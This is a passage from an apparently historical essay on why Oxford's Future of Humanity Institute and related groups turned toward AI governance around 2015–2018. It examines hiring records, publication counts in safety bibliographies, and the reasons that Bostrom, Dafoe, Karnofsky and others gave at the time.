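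The largest gap in the hiring evidence is Dafoe's earlier group, because almost none of its work would appear on a payroll. By January 2017 the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which he and Flynn had set up while he was at Yale, had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. FHI had about 24 people in total, including associates and support staff, and employed one policy researcher. If thirty volunteers each gave four hours a week, together they worked as many hours as three full-time researchers.

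Flynn's start is hard to date for the same reason. Sandberg's history quotes Bostrom recalling that Flynn arrived with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. FHI reported hiring him as research project manager in 2016, so he began working there before his first paid post.

More than thirty people volunteered before there was a programme to hire them, so a lack of interested people was not what delayed GovAI.

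### Why hires came late

FHI advertised Brundage's policy research post three months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and applications closed in January, also before the match. He started four months after the match, so his start date alone could wrongly suggest that it prompted FHI to hire a policy researcher.

The full delay was much longer. FLI invited proposals for policy centres in January 2015, but SAIRC's policy researcher was not at work until 18 months later, nearly 13 months after the award. On the day of the award, the University of Oxford announced that FHI already had positions open for policy analysts. Either this was a routine line in a press release, or FHI's first search found nobody.

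The December advertisement was for three researchers, one each in technical safety, AI policy and AI strategy. In the summer of 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) announced Leike and Brundage as hires for the centre, but nobody for the strategy post, and its review of the year doesn't mention a strategy hire either. FHI seems to have had trouble filling that post.

FHI apparently had more trouble finding people than money. When a commenter on the forum version of the advertisement asked whether FHI was short of funds or talent, someone answering for FHI wrote that British groups working on existential risk had raised about $10m from outside their usual circle of donors, and that "now recruitment is our biggest bottleneck". The advertisement originally said that candidates should normally have a doctorate, but after readers objected, FHI replied that it did hire people without one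 and changed the wording.

FHI's accounts for early 2017 also suggest that it was not short of money. It expected to spend about £1.3m that year and, even with three new hires, to have enough funds to last until early 2020. FHI did say that it would use more funding to add researchers in both technical safety and strategy. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) noted the slow growth of strategy work and presented a career guide by Brundage as an attempt to bring more people into it.

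Carrick Flynn gave the fullest explanation of the shortage in a forum post of September 2017. He had been FHI's main recruiter for more than a year, though he was writing in a personal capacity. His argument runs as follows:

- The important questions in AI strategy are very large, tangled and poorly defined. Somebody must first break them into questions that ordinary research methods can answer, which he calls "disentanglement research".
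- Very few people do this well, and the only good sign that someone can do it is that they have done it before.
- Until they make progress, there is little for other researchers to study and very little policy to recommend. Flynn could think of only three or four recommendations to governments that he trusted, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races.
- So most of the talented people who want to work in the field can't contribute directly yet. They should build careers, especially in government, and be ready to act later.

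Garfinkel's example of a tangled question was which paths AI progress might plausibly take and how policy should differ between them. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or jump suddenly past human abilities. An economist or a lawyer can't do much with this question until somebody has divided it into smaller questions.

Flynn described a second, smaller bottleneck in administration. FHI needed to hire four operations staff in the next few months, and it was hard to build a research group without them. A commenter on his draft added that the field badly needed new institutions but could not know which ones to build until it had answered more of the basic questions.

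If Flynn was right, FHI could have made few governance hires in 2016 and 2017 despite strongly wanting to make more, and the hiring record understates how far it had already turned toward governance. But the shortage depended partly on what FHI was looking for. Flynn's model of a good disentangler was Bostrom. A reader with experience of the medical establishment replied that clever outsiders theorising about complex institutions would mostly "hallucinate some nonsense", and that people with long experience inside governments and companies might be more useful, though the reader admitted that they were also hard to find. Still, an institute that wanted former officials would have run a different search, and perhaps a quicker one.

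University procedure added to the delay. Sandberg recalls that in the early years some new researchers' work also had to make sense to the outside faculty members on FHI's appointment panels. He says that getting one small grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also says that part of the 2018 grant went unspent because the philosophy faculty could not process enough appointments and, from 2020, stopped them altogether.

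### Counting the whole field

To find out whether groups other than FHI hired in the same order, we would want a list of everyone who worked on AI risk, with dates. The closest thing is AI Watch, a public database that Issa Rice began on 23 October 2017. Rice also wrote the first version of the FHI timeline.

Each entry in AI Watch's table of positions lists a person, an organisation, a job title, start and end dates, and how precise each date is. It also records sources, subject, type of employment and the post's relation to AI safety. Contributors find people on archived staff pages, LinkedIn, blogs and Facebook. The instructions in AI Watch's code repository require every date to have a year, month and day, even if the contributor knows only the year. An analyst who ignored the notes on precision could therefore mistake a placeholder for the actual start date.

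Rice acknowledged having no firm rules for inclusion. He looked for people who had published something new about AI safety, even if only on a blog, and noticed whose names came up in online discussions. He included office managers and left out funders. If an organisation worked on catastrophic risks in general, he tried to list only the people who worked on AI, and listed everyone if he couldn't separate them. He also warned that the site was missing many start and end dates, independent researchers, interns and former staff.

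The missing former staff matter most for a count by year. Suppose ten people started in 2012 and another ten in 2017. If six of the first group had left by the time Rice began, and he missed three of them, the database would show seven starts in 2012 and ten in 2017, a 43% rise even though the actual number was the same in both years.

The effect on governance's share is harder to predict. Most governance staff in 2017 had arrived recently, so fewer of them had left, and a list of known people would make governance look larger than it was. But Rice's method favours people who were known on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI risk took place. A political science student volunteering for Dafoe would be easy to miss.

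A list of notable staff can omit the governance researchers relevant to this question. Rice's FHI timeline is meant to include every research fellow, and it has entries for Armstrong, Dewey and Evans joining, but none for Dafoe or for Brundage, whose title was Policy Research Fellow. Counting its staff entries from 2011 to 2018 therefore gives three technical researchers and no governance researchers. AI Watch may have similar gaps, so before counting governance and technical posts across the field, someone would need to check each organisation's entries against that organisation's own reports, as in the FHI table.

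Headcounts from the 2020s can't supply the missing baseline, because their compilers may know only an organisation's founding year and its recent size. If a compiler listed GovAI with 40 people and a founding date of 2018, a chart of staff by founding year would show 40 governance posts appearing in 2018. But the photograph of the new programme that Sandberg prints shows nine people, including Bostrom, an administrator and a web officer.

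## What do publication counts show?

Hiring records miss volunteers and existing staff, who may still publish. A count of papers could therefore date the governance turn better than hiring records can, if it separates governance from technical work and starts well before 2015.

There are three obvious datasets to try. In 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a bibliography of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counts the results of 13 searches in academic databases. The broadest count is *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which maps scientific literature.

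| Dataset | Works counted | Years covered | Separate figure for governance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riedel and Deibel | About 360 papers, books and reports from 17 organisations | 2016–2020 | No, governance is part of "meta" safety |
| Juric and colleagues | Works that match 13 database searches | 1985–2019 | Yes, using two search phrases |
| ETO | About 30,000 articles | 2017–2022 | No |

ETO's count is the least useful here. The annual number of articles it counts grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about 33% a year, but was still only 2% of AI research. Many of the articles concern subjects such as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning (tampering with the data an AI system learns from). Riedel and Deibel's 360 items would be about 1% of ETO's total even if ETO had counted every one, so the AI-risk groups could all have switched to governance without visibly changing ETO's figures.

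### A series that starts in 2016

Riedel and Deibel's database comes much closer to covering the right population. They included only works motivated by concern about transformative AI and left out anything that its authors would probably have written without that concern. They sorted the works into technical safety and "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, planning, deployment strategy, policy and governance. Meta safety is therefore too broad to measure governance, as is the "strategy" category in Farquhar's budget figures, and Riedel and Deibel say they would like to add finer categories.

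The starting date is a worse problem, because a series that begins in 2016 cannot date a change that began in 2014. If the groups were already producing plenty of meta papers in 2016, the number could have jumped the year before or climbed slowly for a decade. We would expect the same series from a sudden turn as from gradual growth, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1.

The database also holds about 570 other items, including earlier papers, blog posts and work from other organisations, but Riedel and Deibel did not try to make this part complete. They found that organisations often lacked full records of their older work. Extending the series backwards with these items would be a mistake, because the compilers searched hardest for work from 2016 onwards. A chart of all 930 items would probably jump in that year even if the groups' output had not.

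Even in years with good coverage, a count of formal papers can appear to show a shift toward governance merely because technical researchers have started publishing elsewhere. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while meta papers did not fall, so the meta share rose. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop. Across all organisations, technical papers fell less, from 92 to 82, and with blog posts included, the number rose from 125 to 161.

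### Two search phrases

Juric and colleagues' count goes back far enough to cover the mid-2010s. Their main finding is a marked rise in AI-safety research since 2015. Most of the growth came from work on interpretability, which tries to explain why an AI system produced a given output, and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. The count mainly reflects engineers responding to the spread of machine learning, so it gives little support for a turn toward governance in 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a later review, puts the start of rapid growth in 2016 and assumes that deep learning was part of the cause.

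Juric and colleagues searched for the exact phrases "AI policy" or "AI governance" and found no significant amount of work on AI policy until 2018, followed by strong growth. This would put the turn about three years after the SAIRC grant, but the search could have missed earlier work that used other terms.

They adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant. This limits how much irrelevant work gets in, but it doesn't measure how much relevant work the search misses. Suppose 100 papers were about governing AI and only ten used either phrase. If a search found those ten and one irrelevant paper, about 91% of its results would be relevant, but it would have missed 90 of the 100 papers.

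Some of the governance work missing from the policy count is probably in the ethics count. The ethics search included "friendly AI", "superintelligence" together with "risk", and "existential risk" together with "AI". A paper on treaties to control superintelligence would therefore count as ethics, and as policy only if it also used one of the two policy phrases. Juric and colleagues find steady growth in ethics from 2003 and a sharp rise in interest from 2010. The published totals don't show how much of that was early work on governance.

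Their reference list also suggests that policy work existed before 2018. When they discuss regulating AI research, they cite a 2014 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which they had classified as general AI safety. They also list a 2016 paper by Brundage and Joanna Bryson, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, among their surveys of AI policy. Neither title contains either search phrase.

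The growth after 2018 may also have little to do with the AI-risk groups. The policy journals that Juric and colleagues name include *Computer Law and Security Review* and *Contemporary Security Policy*, which publish for lawyers and security scholars.

### One activity under several names

Names can be misleading, as SAIRC shows. The proposal, Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, has "policy" in its title, but the institute's July 2015 award announcement listed the same project as the "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence". By December the centre was called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC). Yet according to Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's December newsletter is live*, the centre was then advertising a policy post that also covered "emerging technology governance".

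SAIRC's name lost the word "policy" in 2015, and "governance" arrived with GovAI in late 2017. Dating the work by these names would suggest that Oxford gave up AI policy in 2015, when it received funding for it, and took up governance two years later. A search for the exact phrase "AI policy" would miss all three of SAIRC's names, including the first, which spells out "Artificial Intelligence".

The labels also overlapped within single documents. In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute listed its evidence to Parliament and a paper on policy for superintelligence under "AI strategy", and a workshop on the governance of existential risks under "macrostrategy". Neither of the two papers under "Policy research" is specifically about AI.

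Dafoe's 2018 agenda, by contrast, has the exact phrase "AI Governance" in its title, and version 1.0 came out in the year that Juric and colleagues' policy figures begin to rise. But much of its subject matter is older than the label. The agenda has sections on race dynamics and on how to avoid or end a race, which was already a question on Muehlhauser's 2012 list of problems in AI strategy. Dafoe's 2019 talk still combined all three labels in its title.

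Citations of a well-known title can also inflate a count. Juric and colleagues ran the policy search on every field of the database records. In Scopus, the database they tuned their searches for, those fields normally include reference lists, so a paper on another subject could count as policy work just because it cited Dafoe's agenda.

Adding search terms helps only up to a point, because some terms have other meanings. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists nine terms for the tools people might use to influence advanced AI, including "strategy", "policy" and "governance". But "AI strategy" can also mean a company's plan for adopting AI or the tactics of a game-playing program, so searching for it would return much irrelevant work.

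### From working paper to book

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how good policy would have to change if machines far more capable than people were on the way. They argue, for example, that avoiding a race in which developers neglect safety would deserve much more weight than such coordination problems usually get. The paper is clearly about governance, and a count by publication date would put it in 2020, when it appeared as a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press).

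The argument had been public for more than three years by then. Bostrom and Dafoe were writing the paper in September 2016, and FHI released it that December as a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. An index entry for the 2016 paper gives the version number as 3.4, so colleagues had probably seen earlier drafts.

| Date | Form | Title |
| --- | --- | --- |
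| December 2016 | FHI working paper | *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* |
| 2018 | Version 4.3 | *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach* |
| 2020 | Book chapter | *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* |

Bostrom and colleagues also thank FLI for funding. The working paper came out about 17 months after the SAIRC award, and the book at least four and a half years after the award. Juric and colleagues' count stops at 2019, so it could not include the chapter.

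The choice of date changes what the paper is evidence for. Dated 2020, it looks like a product of GovAI, and FHI's web page for the working paper does credit the programme. But FHI released the paper about a year before it formed GovAI. Dated 2016, it shows that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had worked out a case for governance before there was a programme to employ them. (It doesn't show that their arguments came before the money, since the SAIRC grant was older still.)

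The wording changed along with the date. The 2016 abstract mentions "AI policy" but not "governance", while the 2018 abstract introduces a discussion of "governance and global policy". A search of abstracts for "governance" would therefore date the paper to 2018. The rest of the paper changed too, since a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, mentions significant edits in 2018. Readers who want the paper's 2016 argument therefore need the 2016 text.

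Such delays are common. "Racing to the Precipice" took about three years to appear in a journal. Riedel and Deibel give the example of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory. They date it to 2020, although it was available by 2017 and FHI listed it among its results for 2016. They date a manuscript by its first appearance, then change the date when a journal or book publishes it. Under that rule, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's paper would have moved from 2016 to 2020.

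Publication delays differ between papers, so they can distort the pattern in a count as well as shift it by a few years. Technical papers often go to conferences, which publish quickly. SAIRC's technical paper on interruptible AI systems was finished in April 2016 and presented at a conference the same year. Bostrom finished his paper on openness in AI development that month, but FHI expected a journal to publish it in 2017.

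Unequal publication delays can make a turn appear in the wrong year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the groups wrote ten technical papers and two governance papers a year up to 2014, and ten of each from 2015. If technical papers were published immediately and governance papers took three years, governance would make up 17% of publications until 2017 and 50% in 2018, so a historian using these counts would date the turn three years too late.

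### What a better count would need

A better count would start with a fixed set of authors and venues. Riedel and Deibel's 17 organisations include OpenAI, which launched only in December 2015, and Juric and colleagues warn that a growing number of outlets can itself produce more papers. But a list of people who were active in 2013 would leave out newcomers such as Dafoe, so it would be best to publish two series, one for the people on that list and one for everybody. If governance work rose only in the series for everybody, the groups had recruited new people to do it. If it also rose among the people on the 2013 list, existing researchers had changed subject, as we would expect if an argument or a book had persuaded them.

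Each item would need the date it first circulated. Riedel and Deibel decided against collecting these dates because someone would have to trace every published article by hand. The job is tedious but feasible. At ten minutes an item, their database of about 930 items would take about 155 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work.

The count should also include forum posts and grey literature (reports and working papers that no journal or publisher has issued), because much of the strategy writing before 2015 took these forms. Counting pages on each subject would be fairer than counting titles, which would give a short post the same weight as a long research agenda.

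Even a broader search would miss unpublished work. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* covers web forums and selects works by content instead of terminology, but it still captures an estimated 70% of the relevant work at best, because so much is unpublished. This would affect the dating only if the unpublished share changed over time. Juric and colleagues note that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work, for security reasons. That decision would increase governance's share of published research even if the amount of governance research stayed the same.

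Two people who do not know the dates should then code each text separately by content and report how often they disagree. A coder who believes the field turned toward governance in 2015 may classify a model of AI races as theory if it is dated 2013, but as governance if it is dated 2016. Someone else should first remove the dates, affiliations and reference lists, and replace "strategy", "policy" and "governance" with one neutral word. The blinding would still be imperfect, because a mention of AlphaGo would reveal that a text was from 2016 or later.

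Even after all this, the counts would be small. If the groups produced an average of four governance papers a year, independently of one another, about one year in twenty would have eight or more by chance. A single year with a high count is therefore weak evidence of a turn. A rise from 16 papers in four years to 32 in the next four would be much harder to attribute to chance, but testing for a change in 2015 that way would require counts from 2011 onward, and Riedel and Deibel's full coverage begins five years later.

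## What reasons did people give at the time?

Publication counts can show when people wrote about governance but not why. Between 2015 and 2018, several of the people who funded or began the work gave their reasons in a grant proposal, a funder's reports, research papers and conference slides. Hindsight about how the field developed can't have shaped what they wrote, but a wish to please particular readers could have.

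### Policy before the technology

In the abstract that Kumar reproduces, the SAIRC applicants wrote that policy for past technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after the technologies were implemented, and that catastrophic risks had resulted. They argued that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put into practice, so the strategies had to be developed before anyone could build superintelligence. They saw danger in both the technology and "bad actors", and their one example of a bad actor was an irresponsible government.

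They didn't mention recent progress in AI, the cost of computation or the lead of a few companies. Their argument would have been about as strong in 2005, when Bostrom founded FHI. It may well be why they wanted a policy centre, but it doesn't explain why they asked for one in 2015. FLI's offer of money is the obvious candidate explanation for the timing.

Details that FLI hadn't asked for are better evidence of what the applicants believed than their promise to study policy. FLI's survey of research questions had cited nuclear technology as a policy success, but the applicants used it as a case where policy came too late. FLI's questions for policy centres were about how to find and compare good policies. None treated governments as a source of danger, so the applicants probably brought that worry themselves.

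In October 2015 Daniel Dewey, whose FHI slides of May 2014 had ranked regulation second to technical work, divided research on controlling superintelligence into three areas:

- technical foresight, which studies what superintelligent machines could be like;
- strategy, which asks how society can best reduce the risk of losing control of them;
- system design, which develops the technical abilities that a strategy needs.

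Dewey included strategy because he thought nobody yet knew the best way to reduce the risk. He also thought strategic work could point technical researchers to the right questions and attract people who currently saw no way to help, along with their money. Giving strategy one of three headings was a change, since his 2014 list of research questions had no heading for coordination. But his "strategy" was broad enough to include choosing between technical projects.

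Dewey also thought system design could be especially valuable if superintelligence arrived surprisingly early, so for him faster progress in AI was a reason to do more technical work. Anyone who attributes the governance turn to progress in deep learning has to explain why other people drew a different conclusion from that progress.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) was Open Philanthropy's first overview of the subject. Much of it concerns loss of control, where it relies heavily on Bostrom's book. It also has a section on governments and other organisations that might use advanced AI as a weapon or for social control. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, had suggested that nuclear deterrence could become unstable if one country merely expected another to make a large advance in military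 AI. He thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks.

GiveWell said that such scenarios seemed potentially as important as loss of control, but that MIRI and FHI had not made them a major focus. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that people understood the risks and the policy options poorly, and that it would be premature to advocate regulation, although this gap could have been an argument for funding governance work immediately.

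Nine months later, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued for giving AI more senior staff time than any other focus area that year. He judged causes by how important they were, how much others neglected them, and whether work on them could succeed. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He also wanted more institutions with strong policy expertise to work through possible scenarios and ask how governments, companies and researchers should respond.

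He wanted such institutions mainly because of the risk of misuse. Transformative AI could speed up the development of other powerful technologies, which authoritarians or terrorists might then obtain. He also warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might take too few precautions. His argument does not depend on the cost of computation.

Karnofsky also wanted to guard against premature regulation. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably do harm, by slowing down useful systems or driving research underground or abroad. But the risks had already received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was a real possibility. He was therefore interested in funding institutions that could judge credibly whether governments should step in, even if those institutions advised against it for the foreseeable future. This supports the explanation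 that public and official attention caused the turn, although Karnofsky feared that leaders would act without advice, while Dafoe later wrote that they wanted it.

He was more confident about technical work. His biggest doubt about the whole cause had been whether anything done so early could help, and conversations about open technical problems had done much to remove it. On policy he had only a preliminary feeling that there was useful work to do. He even thought that technical success might be what moved people toward misuse, since they could turn to it once accidents looked easy to prevent. Sandberg's explanation for FHI's interest in governance is nearly the opposite, that a technical solution came to look insufficient. (Karnofsky promised a separate essay on how his own views had changed, and published it that September.)

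### Races and rival states

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, split the long-term problem in two. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions empowered by such systems to use them for the common good. Nine months later, Bostrom (2017), in *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, called the second the governance problem.

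The paper is about whether AI developers should publish their code and methods. OpenAI had launched a few months earlier with "open" in its name, and Bostrom mentions recent interest in the topic as a reason for writing. His main worry is that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI works. A developer with a year's lead could add it and still be ahead, but in a close race a careful developer would lose the lead to a less careful one. The same would happen if safe systems ran a hundred times slower than unsafe ones.

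The 2018 version of the policy paper by Bostrom and colleagues repeats this argument about races and describes another danger that safe design would not remove. Superintelligent AI might help people invent something cheap and easy to build that could destroy humanity. Stopping everyone from building it could take extreme forms of surveillance and global agreement. The example is speculative, but it clearly states the view that technical safety is not enough.

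Dafoe gave more weight to states. According to the summary of his 2017 Boston talk, AI will probably surpass people in strategically important areas within several decades, which could badly destabilise international politics. For Stanford in January 2018, he warned of an international arms race and an unknown but "plausibly impending" deadline.

Dafoe's 2017 slides for machine-learning researchers show how the race argument connects technical safety to politics. A slide on national strategies follows Demis Hassabis's remark about cutting corners, and it is illustrated with a draft report from February 2017 on Chinese investment in American technology. Dafoe also lists several views of how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In one, the problem is manageable if developers have two years after building the system, and almost impossible if they don't. If this view is right, then even with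 a better algorithm, somebody has to secure those two years through an agreement or a large lead.

Dafoe opens his 2018 agenda with a similar scenario. A leading laboratory realises that with a major effort it could reach superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He defines the governance problem partly as preparing for that moment, which includes working out what advice to give the laboratory and what international arrangements would stop firms and countries from racing.

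The table compares these texts with four of the seven explanations. It omits new money, the arrival of a particular person and the gradual growth of the field because nobody gave any of these as a reason for taking up governance.

| Text | Large firms and costly computation | Bostrom's book | Attention from governments and the public | Technical safety is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
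| SAIRC proposal, 2015 | No | No | No | Yes, policy must come first |
| GiveWell, August 2015 | No | Yes, on loss of control | A little, since regulation may come anyway | Partly, since states may misuse AI |
| Dewey, October 2015 | No | No | No | Partly, since the best strategy is unknown |
| Bostrom, April 2016 | Yes, among other factors | Cited as background | No | Yes, because of races |
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | Only through races | As an example of existing work | Yes, as a risk of bad regulation | Yes, because of misuse |
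| Dafoe's slides, 2017 | Yes, as oligopolies | No | Yes, through national strategies | Yes, because of races |
| Dafoe's agenda, 2018 | Yes, as oligopolies | As recommended reading | Yes, leaders want guidance | Yes |

It is hard to tell whether a writer who mentioned races was thinking about computation. People who believe in the compute explanation expect firms to race, but "Racing to the Precipice" had made the argument about races in 2013 without assuming that AI was expensive to build, because the argument requires only a few capable teams.

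### Three claims about computation

The compute explanation combines three claims that people often fail to distinguish: deep learning is advancing, a few firms lead the field, and training the best systems takes vast amounts of computation. Any of them could be true without the others. For example, a firm could lead because it employs the best researchers, and computation could be very expensive but available for anyone to rent.

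The advance of deep learning was common knowledge by 2015. The open letter that FLI published that January, which GiveWell quotes, attributes recent successes in speech recognition and image classification to better theory, more data and more processing power. The letter cites this progress as a reason for research of many kinds. Two years later, Bostrom included AlphaGo near the start of his slides on governance, quoting Lee Sedol's prediction that he would win by "a near landslide" and his shock at losing. Bostrom seems to use the quotations to show how badly an expert can misjudge AI, which is a reason to prepare early but not specifically to work on governance.

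People were slower to cite the lead of a few firms as a reason. In April 2016 Bostrom listed Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the companies whose researchers regularly published their work. That August Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI*, an article for FLI, that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across most subjects. Dafoe warned in 2017 that AI industries might be natural global monopolies, because research has high fixed costs, serving another customer costs almost nothing and established firms have an advantage. His 2018 agenda adds that better AI attracts customers, whose data then improve the AI. Expensive training runs could be part of the fixed costs, but Dafoe didn't single them out.

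Jade Leung of GovAI made the plainest statement in 2018, about three years after SAIRC's grant. According to the description of a talk she gave, in an article on Kumar's page, private firms led the most advanced research and were the only prominent actors to have declared that they wanted to build AGI, so it was critical to decide what part they should play in governance.

Scattered earlier remarks about computation served other purposes. In February 2014, Stuart Russell told GiveWell that policing advanced AI might be feasible because it would require a lot of infrastructure. FLI's 2015 call for proposals mentions hardware only as one of several things that a policy could monitor. GiveWell also quotes a line about "pricey supercomputers" from Bostrom's book, but that line is about how fast AI could improve. Bostrom's point is that if the first human-level system already needed a very expensive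 machine, nobody could quickly give it a thousand times more computing power.

Among the people who founded or funded governance work, the earliest clear argument linking computing power to political control is in Bostrom's paper on openness, from April 2016. (An older one may well survive in a draft or an email.) It runs as follows:

- If every developer has the same algorithms, the main differences left between them are in computing power and data.
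- Computing power is fairly widely distributed, people with money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent.
- A decisive new algorithm could come from one company or a handful of people, who would then hold a large advantage.
- So anyone who would rather see existing governments, elites and ordinary people keep their present share of influence should hope that hardware decides the race.

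Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to gain a large lead through an algorithm than by controlling most of the world's computing power. In 2016 he was treating hardware as the factor that would spread influence, which is close to the reverse of the compute explanation.

He also gave a reason to expect large laboratories to win that has nothing to do with computation. In a footnote he imagines that an AI needs *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. If developers keep their discoveries secret, a lone researcher working for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p*, and a team of *n* finds it with probability *q*:

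> *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)  and  *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

The team is then (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find all the ideas. If *r* is 0.1, *y* is 10 years and the team has ten people, the lone researcher has a 63% chance of finding any given idea, and the team is almost certain to find it. If the AI needs only one idea, the team is about 1.6 times as likely to succeed, but if it needs ten, the team is about 98 times as likely. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. If developers publish everything, and the winner is whoever adds one last idea, this advantage of size largely disappears.

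Whether openness would help or hurt existing powers depended on whether hardware or software was holding AI back, and Bostrom wrote that this was unclear. He had contact with people who might have known, since he thanks DeepMind's three founders for comments or discussion. If FHI had taken up governance because only a few rich organisations could afford the computing, this paper would have been the natural place to say so.

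The best-known measurement came later, in "AI and Compute" by Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which OpenAI published on 16 May 2018. As Dafoe reports it, the post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for the computation used to train leading systems, close to the estimate by Burden and colleagues. By then FHI had employed a policy researcher for almost two years, GovAI had existed for several months, and the first draft of Dafoe's agenda was ten months old. The finished agenda cites the post in a section on modelling AI progress, which treats computing power as one of five inputs, alongside talent, data, insight and money. Elsewhere Dafoe asks how a state might close off AI research or assets "like compute". So by August 2018 controlling computation was one of a great many research questions at GovAI.

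Almost nothing written by the people who began governance work supports the claim that vast training costs motivated them. Their writing gives more support to the claim about leading firms, but only from 2016, which is too late to explain FLI's call for policy centres.

### Why did MIRI go the other way?

MIRI watched the same progress in deep learning and moved further into technical work. In December 2017 it told donors that its view of the strategic situation had changed, so it would explore new lines of technical research alongside its existing mathematical work. It wanted about ten more research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, and was especially interested in people with machine-learning experience.

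Lack of money did not keep MIRI out of governance. It had raised about $3.16m that year, more than its goal, and expected its budget to grow from about $1.9m in 2017 to $3.5m in 2019 if hiring went well. Its case also shows that new money alone does not always lead a group into governance.

MIRI had also considered politics. It explained its strategy by reasoning backwards from a good long-term future to what that future would require. One requirement was an AI project with trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a big enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI believed that no such project existed. Creating one is largely a governance problem, but MIRI chose to work on another requirement, finding approaches to AI that developers could understand well enough to make safe. It also left open who would build AGI. The developer could be anything from a small start-up to a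 multinational collaboration, depending partly on how much capital was needed.

MIRI made policy its priority only in 2023. It gave three main reasons: it had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers were more willing to listen than it had thought. The third reason relates to Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's October 2013 argument about whether politicians would listen. Progress in AI contributed to the shift, but MIRI changed course only after it had also revised its view of governments.

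Deep learning affected both FHI and MIRI, so it can't by itself explain the turn toward governance. It may explain why both groups expanded, but not why FHI looked for a political scientist while MIRI looked for engineers.

A defender of the compute explanation can reply that the two groups were never comparable. In descriptions GiveWell collected in 2015, MIRI does "foundational mathematical research", while FHI uses mathematics, philosophy and science to study big-picture questions. FHI belonged to a university and could host a Yale professor on sabbatical. Since June 2014, MIRI had planned to leave most strategy work to FHI and others. If the groups had divided the labour, the same news could have pushed each further into its own speciality.

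This reply is good, and it makes MIRI a weak control case. But it implies that deep learning explains only the urgency of the change, while skills, university ties and the division of labour explain its direction. Skills can't be the whole explanation either, because MIRI went ahead with its new priorities despite doubts about whether its skills suited them. When it announced the priorities, one reader asked whether staff recruited for technical ability could do policy work, and a dissenting note published with the announcement argued that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage.

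Open Philanthropy is arguably a better comparison than MIRI, since a funder can pay for whatever skills it wants. Its staff followed the same progress in AI, and Karnofsky was already asking for policy institutions in May 2016. But most of its early dedicated governance grants did not come until 2017 and 2018. Karnofsky had warned that he could make few grants in the field quickly, so the delay may have been due to a shortage of governance groups to fund.

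### What the writers had reason to leave out

All of these writers had an audience in mind. Dafoe explains in his agenda that he concentrates on extreme risks partly because he is addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize them, including many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanks Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and FLI for funding, and at least two of the three had an explicit interest in catastrophic risk.

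Unlike the agenda, Dafoe's slides for machine-learning researchers begin with safety in finance and transport, fairness in hiring and lending, and the effects of AI on jobs and privacy, and turn to the larger dangers afterwards. A historian who had only the slides would think that near-term harms played a bigger part in founding GovAI than the agenda suggests.

Other writers had reasons to play down their interest in governments. Karnofsky described his post as part of a communications strategy. He worried that raising the profile of AI risk could lead to bad regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to the subject. Muehlhauser had shown similar caution in 2012. Public texts could therefore make the AI-risk groups look less interested in governance than they were in private.

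The reasons are also not fully independent, even though they come from seven texts by several writers. Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview includes Amodei's worry about nuclear deterrence. Dafoe's slides and agenda include related worries, and Dafoe especially thanks Amodei, among others. Bostrom thanks Dafoe, Flynn and Muehlhauser in his paper on openness, and Dewey had joined Open Philanthropy by the time Karnofsky wrote his case. Karnofsky listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations, because his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views.

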